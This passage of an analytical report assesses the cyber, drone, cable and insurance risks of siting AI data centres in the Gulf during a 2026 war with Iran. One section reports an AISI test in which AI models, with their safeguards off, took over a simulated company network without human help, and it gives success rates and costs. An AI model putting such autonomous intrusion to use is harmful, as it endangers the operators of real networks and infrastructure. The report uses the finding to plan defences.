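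In November, the UAE's cybersecurity chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, gave a fuller official account, saying that attackers had used wipers, malware that erases data as Shamoon did, against electricity, water, desalination, education and health systems (The National, *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*, 2026). The Barakah nuclear power plant was also a target (Khaleej Times, *Over 40 cyber groups tried to attack UAE infrastructure amid regional crisis*, 2026). *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure* (Ali, 2026) reports that the authorities stopped the attempts on power, water, education and health systems. Al Kuwaiti blames networks linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards for many of the attacks. He also says that attackers' use of AI agents makes attacks harder to trace, which is a reason to be cautious about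 his attributions.

There is better evidence of successful Iranian attacks on industrial controllers in the United States. Seven American agencies issued the latest version of the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in July. Several organisations had suffered disruption and financial losses by April, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026). Data centres use similar controllers for pumps and generators, so a site in Texas is exposed to these hackers too, even though Iranian drones cannot reach it.

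No cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have disabled an AI data centre in the Gulf. Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times, but drones had caused that damage. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few large AI clusters were running during the war and operators have commercial reasons not to disclose smaller incidents.

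### What "600,000 attacks a day" counts

Emirati officials have given several totals for cyberattacks. In April, Al Kuwaiti said that attacks had risen from 200,000 to 600,000 since the start of the war. In September he reported 640,000 in a single day and up to 800,000 a day at the peak of the conflict, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). He said that the April total included ransomware, data leaks, wipers and defaced websites, but did not say what counted as one attack.

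Totals this large are usually made up mostly of automated attempts that security software blocks, such as scans for open connections and password guesses. One automated scanning program could easily produce 640,000 attempts a day, which is about seven a second. If the officials counted the same way each time, the totals may show that hostile activity increased, but they don't measure how many attackers got in or how much damage they did.

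By contrast, 96% of the Gulf cyber incidents that the Russian security company Positive Technologies recorded in the first half of 2026 happened in the first quarter, and 35% of the half-year total were in the UAE, according to Gulf News' *UAE's digital success comes with a price* (2026). The company's researchers warned that many attacks probably go undetected. A company choosing a site would learn more from how many hours hackers have stopped power, cooling or cloud services than from either count.

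### How AI changes the threat

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, represents a business doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences than the institute's earlier company network and no deliberately planted way in.

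The simulated company network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on one computer, without a login for the company's systems, and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

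The models had several advantages that an attacker might not have against a real data centre:

| In the test | At a real data centre |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | An attacker must get around them or use a model without them |
| A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services | An attacker must first get that far |
| Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching | A security team might notice and respond |
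| One Windows password protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates | The operator may have both in place |
| The network was small, with no real users or cloud login services | The network is larger and harder to map, but may have more weak points |
| The goal was one administrator's password data | An attacker still has to find and understand the power or cooling controls |

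The result is strong evidence that AI can do the skilled work of moving through a company's network once it has a foothold. It is weaker evidence that AI could shut down a data centre, because Zero Energy contains no pumps or generators. An earlier AISI test, Cooling Tower, is more relevant because it simulates an industrial control system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

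The models still fail at some difficult tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "Elite".

Cost may matter more than skill. An amateur attacker on RAND's scale can spend up to $1,000, enough for five GPT-6.2 Astra runs. An attacker who once had to choose a few valuable targets could try every supplier with remote access to a data centre.

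OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring currently hinder hackers from using the Astra models, but they will not cover comparable models that anyone can download. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking capabilities during 2027, based on AISI research that estimates open models lag by four to six months. Nebius plans to start using its share of Oxagon at the end of 2027, so the operator should design the site's controls to withstand an attacker with such a model.

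Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. That helps most with software they can fix quickly, and the NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates within hours. An operator can rarely update a cooling controller that fast, because it has to keep running and the manufacturer may need to test the update. AI could therefore give attackers a bigger advantage against plant-room equipment than against cloud software.

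### Defences and how to test them

The most useful defence is to separate the power and cooling controls from the internet and the office network. Staff can still send temperature readings out through a one-way link that carries no commands back in. If a contractor needs remote access, staff can open a monitored connection for that job and close it afterwards.

A network diagram is weak evidence that networks are separate, since a single badly configured router exposed the protected part of Zero Energy. A better check is to give outside testers an ordinary office account and a contractor's account and ask them to try to reach a pump controller. The tenant should see their full report and the results of a second test after the repairs.

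Staff also need to be able to run the site by hand. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the utilities restored it within hours by sending workers to close the breakers by hand. A data centre operator can test this ability by turning off the cooling software for an hour and having the night shift run the pumps and chillers from local panels, using thermometers that do not depend on the software. The test is most convincing on a hot August night, but the operator should reduce the computing load first in case something goes wrong.

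If a cyberattack damages equipment, spare equipment and backup suppliers shorten the outage. The operator can keep spare pumps, controllers and clean copies of the controllers' software on site, and have a second company ready to do repairs. Large transformers are harder to replace because a new one can take years to arrive. Buying the same controller from two distributors gives little protection against a flaw in its design.

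Recovery drills should cover administrators' accounts as well as machines. In a useful drill, the operator assumes that an intruder controls every account, then rebuilds the login system and cooling controls from offline copies. The developer restores a checkpoint in a different data centre and confirms that training resumes correctly. Both should record how long their recovery takes, because restoring from backups could take six hours or three weeks.

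The host country's cyber agency can help by warning one company about an attack it has seen on another. The UAE Cyber Security Council said in August that national teams had contained advanced attacks on aviation, energy and education before the attacks disrupted vital systems. Outsiders cannot check that claim. A security executive at the American company Trellix also says the region is much better prepared than it was a few years ago, though Trellix sells security products there.

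Accepting help from the host government's cybersecurity agency is risky for a foreign developer, because that government might also spy on it. During an emergency, the agency might ask for network records or access to machines that hold model weights. The developer and the agency can agree in advance to share details of the malware and the attackers' internet addresses while keeping officials out of those machines. American agencies could provide some of the same warnings, but they cannot repair substations in the UAE.

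### One utility and one operator

Using separate buildings gives little protection if one fault can stop them all. Suppose two data centres are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. The figure rises to about 44 hours if half of each site's downtime comes from something they share, such as a grid or a login system.

Khazna runs most of the UAE's data centres, and state bodies control the power supply there and in Saudi Arabia. This central control can speed up repairs, because one authority can decide which customers get power first, but it also means that an intruder in the right control room could affect many sites.

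Water and electricity supplies can fail together where one plant produces both. In July 2026 Iran attacked such a plant in Kuwait, damaging many of its generating units, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Says Iran Attacked Power and Water Desalination Plant, Causing Damage* (2026). A cyberattack on a combined plant could also interrupt both supplies, though for a shorter time. A data centre that uses evaporative cooling might then have enough diesel to keep its chips running but not enough water to cool them.

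An attack could also spread from the data centres to the grid. If a hacker used one operator's accounts to switch off several large sites at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilise the grid. Giving each site its own controls would reduce that danger.

Mehdi Paryavi of the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, argues in Computer Weekly's *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies* that operators should add locations instead of only adding spare equipment at one site. Using several locations helps protect against a fire or a drone attack, and the UAE is considering it for the 5 GW campus. It would protect much less against hackers if Khazna ran every site with the same administrator accounts and cooling software. Khazna has not published enough about its systems for outsiders to know whether it does.

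A tenant that rents a second site as a backup should ask for a list of everything the two sites share, including substations, water plants, network carriers, maintenance contractors and administrator accounts. The operator can disconnect the first site's control room and login system during a drill to test whether the second site keeps working without them.

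## Missile and drone attacks on data centres

Drones have done far more damage to Gulf data centres than any known cyberattack. In March 2026 Iranian drones put Amazon's cloud sites in the UAE and Bahrain out of service. The Stack described this as apparently the first physical attack on a giant cloud company's data centre. Six months later, Amazon told customers it could not recover some of their data. The sites ran everyday services such as banking apps, but AI data centres depend on the same kinds of buildings, power supply and cooling.

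### The attacks on Amazon

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE, and each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one zone should not affect the others.

On 1 March, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of its UAE zones, causing sparks and a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the notice, which gave the time as about 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. The fire department shut off both the grid supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire.

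Nearly 36 hours after its first report, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, leaving two of the three zones there barely working. A drone strike nearby had also damaged a third facility in Bahrain, where Amazon had reported a zone offline on 2 March. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) quotes Amazon's list of the damage, including broken structures, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

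Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Amazon asked customers to move their work out of both regions.

In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. At the end of the month Amazon said repairs in the UAE would take several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services there were still disrupted. Amazon had waived its March charges in the region, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and then suspended billing, according to an Ars Technica story carried by the feed chat.macaw.me.

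Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had destroyed Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed the strike when AzerNEWS published *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers would hardly have noticed a strike, but it could have ruined machines from which Amazon hoped to recover data.

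*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain, or only in the UAE zone that caught fire on 1 March. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones. One of these was running normally on 2 March, but Amazon later listed it as affected, according to *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Amazon promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for restoring service in either country.

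### Why the backup plan failed

Amazon keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). At that distance, a fire or flood is unlikely to reach two zones, and customers can still copy data between them almost instantly. But a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach any of the zones, and the fences, guards and cameras at the sites are meant to stop intruders, not drones.

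Losing two of three zones is much worse than losing one. Many cloud databases keep a copy of each record in all three zones and, to prevent conflicting versions, accept a change only when two copies agree. These databases can keep working if one zone fails, but if two fail they stop accepting changes because only one copy is left.

The surviving zone may also be too small to carry the full load. If three equal zones each run at two-thirds of capacity, any two have just enough spare capacity to take over the work of the third. If two fail, the last zone would have to carry twice the load it can handle.

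The zones also depended on one another more than customers expected. When only one Bahrain zone was down, the software company Kong tried to move its service to the others, but essential Amazon services were not responding there either, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers with copies in another country could still recover, and Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) advised them to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe.

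Some organisations had no copies abroad because the law required them to keep their data at home. Christian says Gulf banks, hospitals and government agencies must choose between losing data to a missile and paying heavy fines for storing it abroad. Amazon says most Bahrain customers left before the second zone failed, but it conceded that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*. A government that wants local AI services to survive a war will probably have to let companies keep an encrypted copy of their data abroad.

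### Did Iran choose the data centres deliberately?

The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the UAE were almost certainly deliberate. Drones directly struck two facilities and disabled two zones that Amazon had built apart, which stray drones or falling debris would be unlikely to do. The March evidence from Bahrain is weaker, because a drone that lands near a data centre may have had another target. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* also describes the attacks as deliberate and suggests that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate.

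Iran has given more than one reason for the attacks. According to Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*, a Romanian news report, Tehran described the attacks on data centres and American businesses as a response to US bombing of civilian facilities in Iran. In July, Tehran cited the American air strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant as an example. On this reasoning, a data centre is a target because it is valuable to the American economy, whatever it runs.

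Iranian officials also accuse technology companies of helping the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) takes this explanation seriously, citing reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. It also argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia took America's side when they gave up Chinese technology in return for chips.

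Although the military has used Claude, there is no public evidence that the damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain hosted any military work. Amazon has data centres around the world and runs separate regions in the United States for classified government work. But Iran cannot see what runs on a particular server, and a tenant with only civilian customers would find it hard to prove that to an enemy. A developer's contract with the Pentagon could therefore increase the danger to its Gulf data centre even if all the military work is done in Virginia.

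Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The base's air defences might help protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit a data hall.

### Iran's threats and the state of the war

In March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of potential targets that included Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud sites in Israel and the Gulf. Later that month they named 17 American companies and G42, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf's tech infrastructure* (2026) reported that Iran was also targeting Nvidia, whose chips Stargate UAE and Humain depend on.

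Iran's armed forces singled out Stargate UAE in an April video. It included a map purportedly showing the site's location, which was not publicly known at the time, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' sources confirmed the location, so secrecy now gives the site little protection.

Iran then extended its threats to Gulf governments and investors. In October Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned them not to support AI companies "aiding invasions". He also announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority", which would take coercive action against anyone who did, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. His warning covered nearly everything that Gulf governments offer AI companies, including finance, land and cheap electricity.

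Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has made the most far-reaching threat. In October he said that data cables and AI sites across the region could come under attack if fighting with the United States resumed. In late November he told CNN that attacks on data centres could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). He tied this threat to new American strikes on Iran, so he probably meant it partly as a deterrent.

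Those strikes could come soon. The United States began a naval blockade of Iran in April, paused it in June after the two sides signed a memorandum, and resumed it in July when the truce collapsed. The two countries kept exchanging limited strikes in October and November, according to the Russian magazine Expert, which cites NBC. On 1 December President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had "clear, specific" plans to break the blockade, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

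Three days later Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike Iran again once it had a new government, and Rezaei said Iran would not compromise on its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The Houthis, Yemeni rebels allied with Iran, also threaten Saudi sites. Their attacks have forced the kingdom to postpone its main investment conference, EnterpriseAM reported in October. The Saudi AI projects on the Red Sea are still in danger, even though they are farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

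### Redesigning the UAE campus

The UAE planned to put all 5 GW of its AI campus on one 26-square-kilometre site. In September four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 said only that work was going as planned and that it was continually reviewing the project's details.

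Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

| Measure | What it would protect against | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, dispersed sites | Losing the whole campus in one attack | Each individual site |
| Underground or mountain halls | Blasts and drones that reach the building | Power lines, substations and outdoor cooling |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Fragments and near misses | Equipment outside the walls |
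| Interceptors | Drones and missiles on their way in | The site, if the attacker sends more than they can stop |
| Electronic jamming | Drones that rely on satellite or radio signals | Targets of weapons that steer without them |
| Spare power and cooling | Loss of one generator, pump or supply line | Sites where an attack destroys the spares too |

The two people briefed on the mountain sites said the sites would hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Moving ordinary AI clusters underground would be much harder, because a gigawatt of computers produces a gigawatt of heat, which has to reach the open air through equipment that drones can hit.

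Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that nets and jammers are among the cheaper forms of protection, while interceptors and underground halls are among the more expensive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called data centres "soft targets" and said the cost of protecting them made the economics of building in the Gulf more uncertain. He had opposed building American AI data centres there before the war. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would delay the campus.

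Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned in June 2025 that the planned Gulf data centres would be within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles. He suggested that Congress make American companies building there contribute $3 billion a year to defending the sites, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). Over 5 GW, that would be $600 million per gigawatt, slightly more than the entire electricity bill of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt American site, so even free power would not offset it.

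#### What dispersal costs a training run

Operators can spread inference across distant sites with little drawback, but training is harder to divide. When several chips share the calculation for one part of a model, they exchange results many times in every training step. A signal takes half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre, about a thousand times as long as it takes to cross a building, so those chips have to be close together.

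Developers can instead give every site a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. At the end of each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated, average them, and continue from the same updated weights. If the model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, a site has to send 2 TB per exchange.

Suppose two sites work this way, each step takes 20 seconds, and the chips wait while the data travels. The table gives the share of time the chips would spend waiting.

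| Speed of the link in each direction | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 160 gigabits a second | 83% | 4.8% |
| 1.6 terabits a second | 33% | 0.5% |
| 16 terabits a second | 4.8% | 0.05% |

Leaving the chips idle for 4.8% of the time on Epoch's site would waste about $400 million a year, more than the $251 million that the Saudi cloud tariff could save. Good software reduces the loss by sending some of the data while the chips are still calculating. Exchanging data less often also helps, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the model may learn less from each step. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that small models could learn well with hundreds of steps between exchanges, and Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. A dispersed campus could therefore still handle large training runs,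 provided the UAE built very fast links between the sites.

Those links would undermine the cap on outgoing data that protects the weights from theft, because 2 TB takes 10 seconds to send at 1.6 terabits a second. The developer would have to guard every site and the equipment at both ends of each cable as a single network.

If a developer split its computers equally among five sites, it would lose a fifth of them, rather than all of them, in an attack that destroyed one site. It could then resume training at the other four from a checkpoint. But an attacker would have more chances to hit at least one site, and the UAE would need interceptors at all five.

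### Insurance

Insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM, but no premium for a Gulf AI site is public. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so the owner needs separate cover. If the annual premium on Epoch's $44 billion site rose by 0.1% of the site's value, the owner would pay $44 million more a year. An increase of about 0.6% of the site's value would cancel the saving from the Saudi tariff. Insurers may also refuse to cover that much property in a war zone at any price.

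A tenant that rents everything would leave most of this bill to the landlord, though the landlord might later raise the rent to recover it. Insurance can pay for new servers, but it cannot restore lost data, such as the data Amazon's customers lost in Bahrain, or make up the months a developer would fall behind its rivals. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, acknowledged that the region now carries a "risk premium" because infrastructure there might be "blown up", according to Latitude Media.

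### Sea cables and the Strait of Hormuz

A data centre that survives an attack can still lose its foreign customers if the submarine cables fail. Six cable systems run close together through Omani waters in the Strait of Hormuz, so one incident could cut several. They carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth, according to figures from the research company TeleGeography cited in Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian version of CNN's analysis. The Red Sea matters far more to the rest of the world, because about 90% of communications between Europe and Asia pass through it.

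The danger varies within the Gulf:

- Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait depend most on cables through Hormuz, though they also have routes over land.
- The UAE has landing points on its other coast, outside the strait.
- Saudi Arabia gets most of its international bandwidth through the Red Sea, where the Houthis are the greater threat.

Iran has talked about charging for the Gulf's subsea internet cables as well as cutting them. In May Tasnim and Fars, news agencies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed that the cables lie in Iranian territory. Tasnim called for licence fees and sole control of repairs by Iranian companies, according to Steptoe's *Iran War Threatens Strait of Hormuz Subsea Internet Cables*. In November shipping sources reported several Iranian vessels anchored near the cable route. This is weak evidence of a plan to cut the cables, since ships anchor in the Gulf for many reasons.

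The network has coped with cuts before. In 2024 a ship that the Houthis had hit dragged its anchor through three Red Sea cables. Another 11 kept working, but the repairs took months. Masha Kotkin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told CNN that the hard part is getting a specialised ship, insurance for it, calm water, and a reasonable expectation that nobody will attack it, not the repair work itself. The internet analyst Doug Madory said in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that closing the Red Sea and Hormuz routes at once would be "a globally disruptive event".

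Cable cuts, like network attacks, would do little harm to a training run. They would do much more harm to the service the UAE hopes to provide, which would answer AI queries from half the world's population, and they could stop a developer from supervising its machines from abroad. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on cables in the region by 2030, and in September Iraq agreed to carry Gulf data to Europe overland. However, Știrile ProTV reports that the threat of renewed fighting has put some new routes on hold.

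Data centre builders bring in supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. Its closure has delayed some projects, according to a consultancy cited by EnterpriseAM, though worldwide shortages have also caused delays.

### How serious the damage has been

The March strikes damaged only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centres, by Latitude Media's count. The market research firm Arizton counts about 115, perhaps because it uses a stricter definition, but three is still under 3% of that total. A week after the attacks, the investment company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. EnterpriseAM reports that more than $100 billion of major AI construction has generally continued across the Gulf. The Middle East Institute concludes that Iran failed to change the region's plans.

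Strikes on a small share of sites disabled Amazon's cloud regions in two countries, and more than six months later Amazon had restored neither. For a company that needs its computers every day, the length of the outage matters more than the share of sites hit.

Continued construction also doesn't necessarily show confidence, because builders have often signed contracts and bought equipment before a war starts, and stopping can cost more than finishing. New commitments are better evidence, and so far they are mixed. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment in September, but only $2 billion of that was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant who works on the region's data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. He also warned against treating the war as the only problem, because the Gulf still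 has to find enough customers.

Rezaei's prediction of an American economic collapse is much less convincing. The analysts CNN consulted thought that widespread and sustained attacks would seriously harm the Gulf's economies but do little damage to the American economy. Jonathan Hjembo of TeleGeography said that only 3% of the world's commercial data centres are in the Middle East. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* says that Rezaei gave no evidence for his claim, and cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the global data centre market by 2030.

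Kotkin expects the host countries to suffer most, since they would lose their reputation as safe places to invest. An individual American company could still be badly hurt. If OpenAI took the full gigawatt once planned for it in Abu Dhabi and used it for training, one successful attack could set back its next model even if the damage to the American economy were slight.

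## Deciding which work to place in the Gulf and on what terms

An attack on Stargate UAE would hurt a developer far more if the site held a half-trained model than if it was used to answer questions from local banks. Companies and the government that licenses the chips therefore need to decide separately on each kind of work. Brookings likewise argues that Washington should ask which work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, instead of whether to allow AI sites abroad.

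### Four uses of a Gulf site

| Use | What the company gains | What it exposes | What should rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Power, finance, perhaps an earlier start | Unreleased weights, research methods, months of work | A landlord who can reach the chips; no recent checkpoint abroad |
| Adapting a model for the region | Better Arabic, local data, government partners | The original model's weights and the local data | An unreleased starting model; secret instructions from the host about what the model may say |
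| Serving regional users | Customers whose data must stay in the country | Weights of a model on sale, users' conversations | Host access to conversations; no way to restore the service elsewhere |
| Running the host government's systems | A large, steady customer | Weights, state secrets, the company's reputation | Use against dissidents; military work in a building shared with other tenants |

Training has the least reason to be in the Gulf. Brookings points out that it depends far less on location than inference does, because no user is waiting for an answer. Developers can therefore train wherever power and security are best. A Gulf site would need SL4 protection, which no leading developer is known to have. Even if Gulf power is free, developers should train their leading models elsewhere until chips can resist physical attack by a site owner with tools and time.

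Adapting a model means continuing its training on a smaller set of data, such as Arabic dialects or Emirati court rulings. This takes far fewer chips than training from scratch, so the electricity price hardly matters. The main reason to do it locally is that the law may forbid a ministry or hospital from sending its data abroad. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper that applies an economic model of AI policy to India and the Gulf, recommends that governments publish the origin of each dataset and the consent behind it. That would also help outsiders see what a host had put into a model. A developer can remove the risk of theft by starting from an open model, whose weights anyone can already download.

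The best commercial case is for serving regional users. Saudi and Emirati rules favour keeping data in the country, especially for government and regulated industries, according to War on the Rocks. American cloud companies are building for these customers. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November, and Amazon plans to offer up to 50 MW in the kingdom by 2028, EnterpriseAM reports. Being close to users matters little for now, since a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt and back, which few people would notice in an answer that takes several seconds. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect such delays to matter more as robots and live translation spread.

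A host government's own systems usually have to stay in the country. The safest arrangement for a developer is to supply an open or older model that the government runs in its own building, so that the government carries the risk of attack. The government may want more, because it fears losing access to American models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an export-control directive to a leading AI developer, ostensibly over the cyber risks of releasing its system widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which describes the episode, calls access to such models "a privilege granted by the producing state". A host could reasonably respond by asking for a permanent local copy of the weights, which the developer should refuse if the model is its best.

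### How much risk cheap power can pay for

A company that owns its site can compare the power saving with the chance of losing the site. The saving disappears when:

added yearly chance of total loss × value of the site = yearly saving on power

"Added" means on top of the chance at the best alternative site. The table uses the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt and Epoch AI's higher estimate of $44 billion.

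| Yearly saving on power | Break-even chance, $30 billion site | Break-even chance, $44 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| $144 million (Saudi cloud rate, PUE of 1.5) | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| $251 million (Saudi cloud rate, PUE of 1.14) | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| $591 million (free power) | 2.0% | 1.3% |

For the $30 billion site, the savings from the Saudi tariff would offset an added risk of losing the site of between one in 200 and one in 120 a year. Over the 15 years of the Saudi price promise, that adds up to a 7–11% chance of loss. Free power would offset a risk of one in 50 a year. The break-even risk rises as the servers age and the site loses value, doubling once the site is worth $15 billion.

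Whether the real risk is higher depends on the site. The March strikes damaged about 1.3% of the Gulf's data centres. If a similar war came every ten years and did the same damage, an average site's yearly risk would be about 0.1%, which the savings from the Saudi tariff would easily cover. But Iran's armed forces have threatened Stargate UAE by name. If the campus had a 10% chance of being destroyed in such a war, its yearly risk would be 1%. The savings from the Saudi tariff would not cover that, but the savings from free power would. These probabilities are only illustrative. The current war is not over, so the risk for 2027 is higher than any long-run average.

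### What the sum leaves out

In April, insurers priced the same risk far above break-even. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that $100 million of war and terrorism cover cost $5 million a year, up from $250,000 before the war. At that rate, covering a $30 billion site would cost $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times what free power is worth. S&P put the rate even higher, at 6–8% of a property's value, according to *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business Insurance, 2026).

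Insurers charge for partial damage, uncertainty and the danger of many claims at once as well as for total losses, so those prices don't mean they expected to lose one building in 20 every year. Prices may also have peaked in April. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much lower premiums of 0.5% of the investment for a short war and 1% for a long one. Even those would cost $150 million to $300 million a year, about as much as the Saudi tariff saves.

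The amount of cover on offer is a bigger problem than the price. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman that before the war a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for one data centre, but by April the limit was about $100 million. In July Aon (2026) expanded its data centre programme to $5 billion of property cover and up to $1 billion for terrorism, but its announcement lists no war cover. An owner should find out in advance whether the insurer would treat a Houthi drone attack as terrorism or war.

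Big campuses are hard to insure even in peaceful countries. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a campus's value may be uninsured. In Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026), the insurer Zurich warns that many lenders want cover for a project's full value, though two other insurers, Coface and Allianz, told the magazine they were not worried about capacity. A Gulf project that relies on outside loans would probably need a guarantee from the host state to replace the missing war cover.

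#### Closures and early openings

A strike is more likely to close a site than to destroy it. Each day of closure would cost Epoch's gigawatt site about $22 million, so six months would cost $4 billion. An added 4–6% yearly chance of such a closure would cancel the tariff saving even if every server survived. Amazon's outages in the UAE and Bahrain have already lasted longer than six months. Insurance may not help, because an outage without physical damage rarely triggers an ordinary property policy, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026). McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* warns that some insurers may also try to exclude state-sponsored cyberattacks.

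The best argument for the Gulf is that a data centre could open sooner there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW American data centre over 12 years and found that a one-year delay would cost it about $550 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. For a one-gigawatt site, opening six months earlier would be worth roughly $3 billion. Spread over 12 years at 10% interest, that is $440 million a year, enough to offset an extra 1.5% yearly chance of losing a $30 billion site. A Gulf site that opened six months later than its rival would lose the same amount, which is more than the Saudi tariff saves.

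#### Stolen weights

A thief could copy the same model from a small site as from a large one. Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if someone stole its best model. At a 1 GW site, the savings from the Saudi tariff would offset an added theft risk of 1.4–2.5% a year. At a 50 MW site, the savings would be only $7 million to $13 million a year, which would offset an added risk of about 0.1%. Cheap power therefore cannot justify sending a leading model to a small inference site, so the income from customers there would have to.

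### Contract terms that move the risk

A contract can pass some of these losses to the landlord, the host state or an insurer. Disputes over power stations, solar farms and aircraft give some idea of how well each term would work.

| Term | What a tenant should ask for | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
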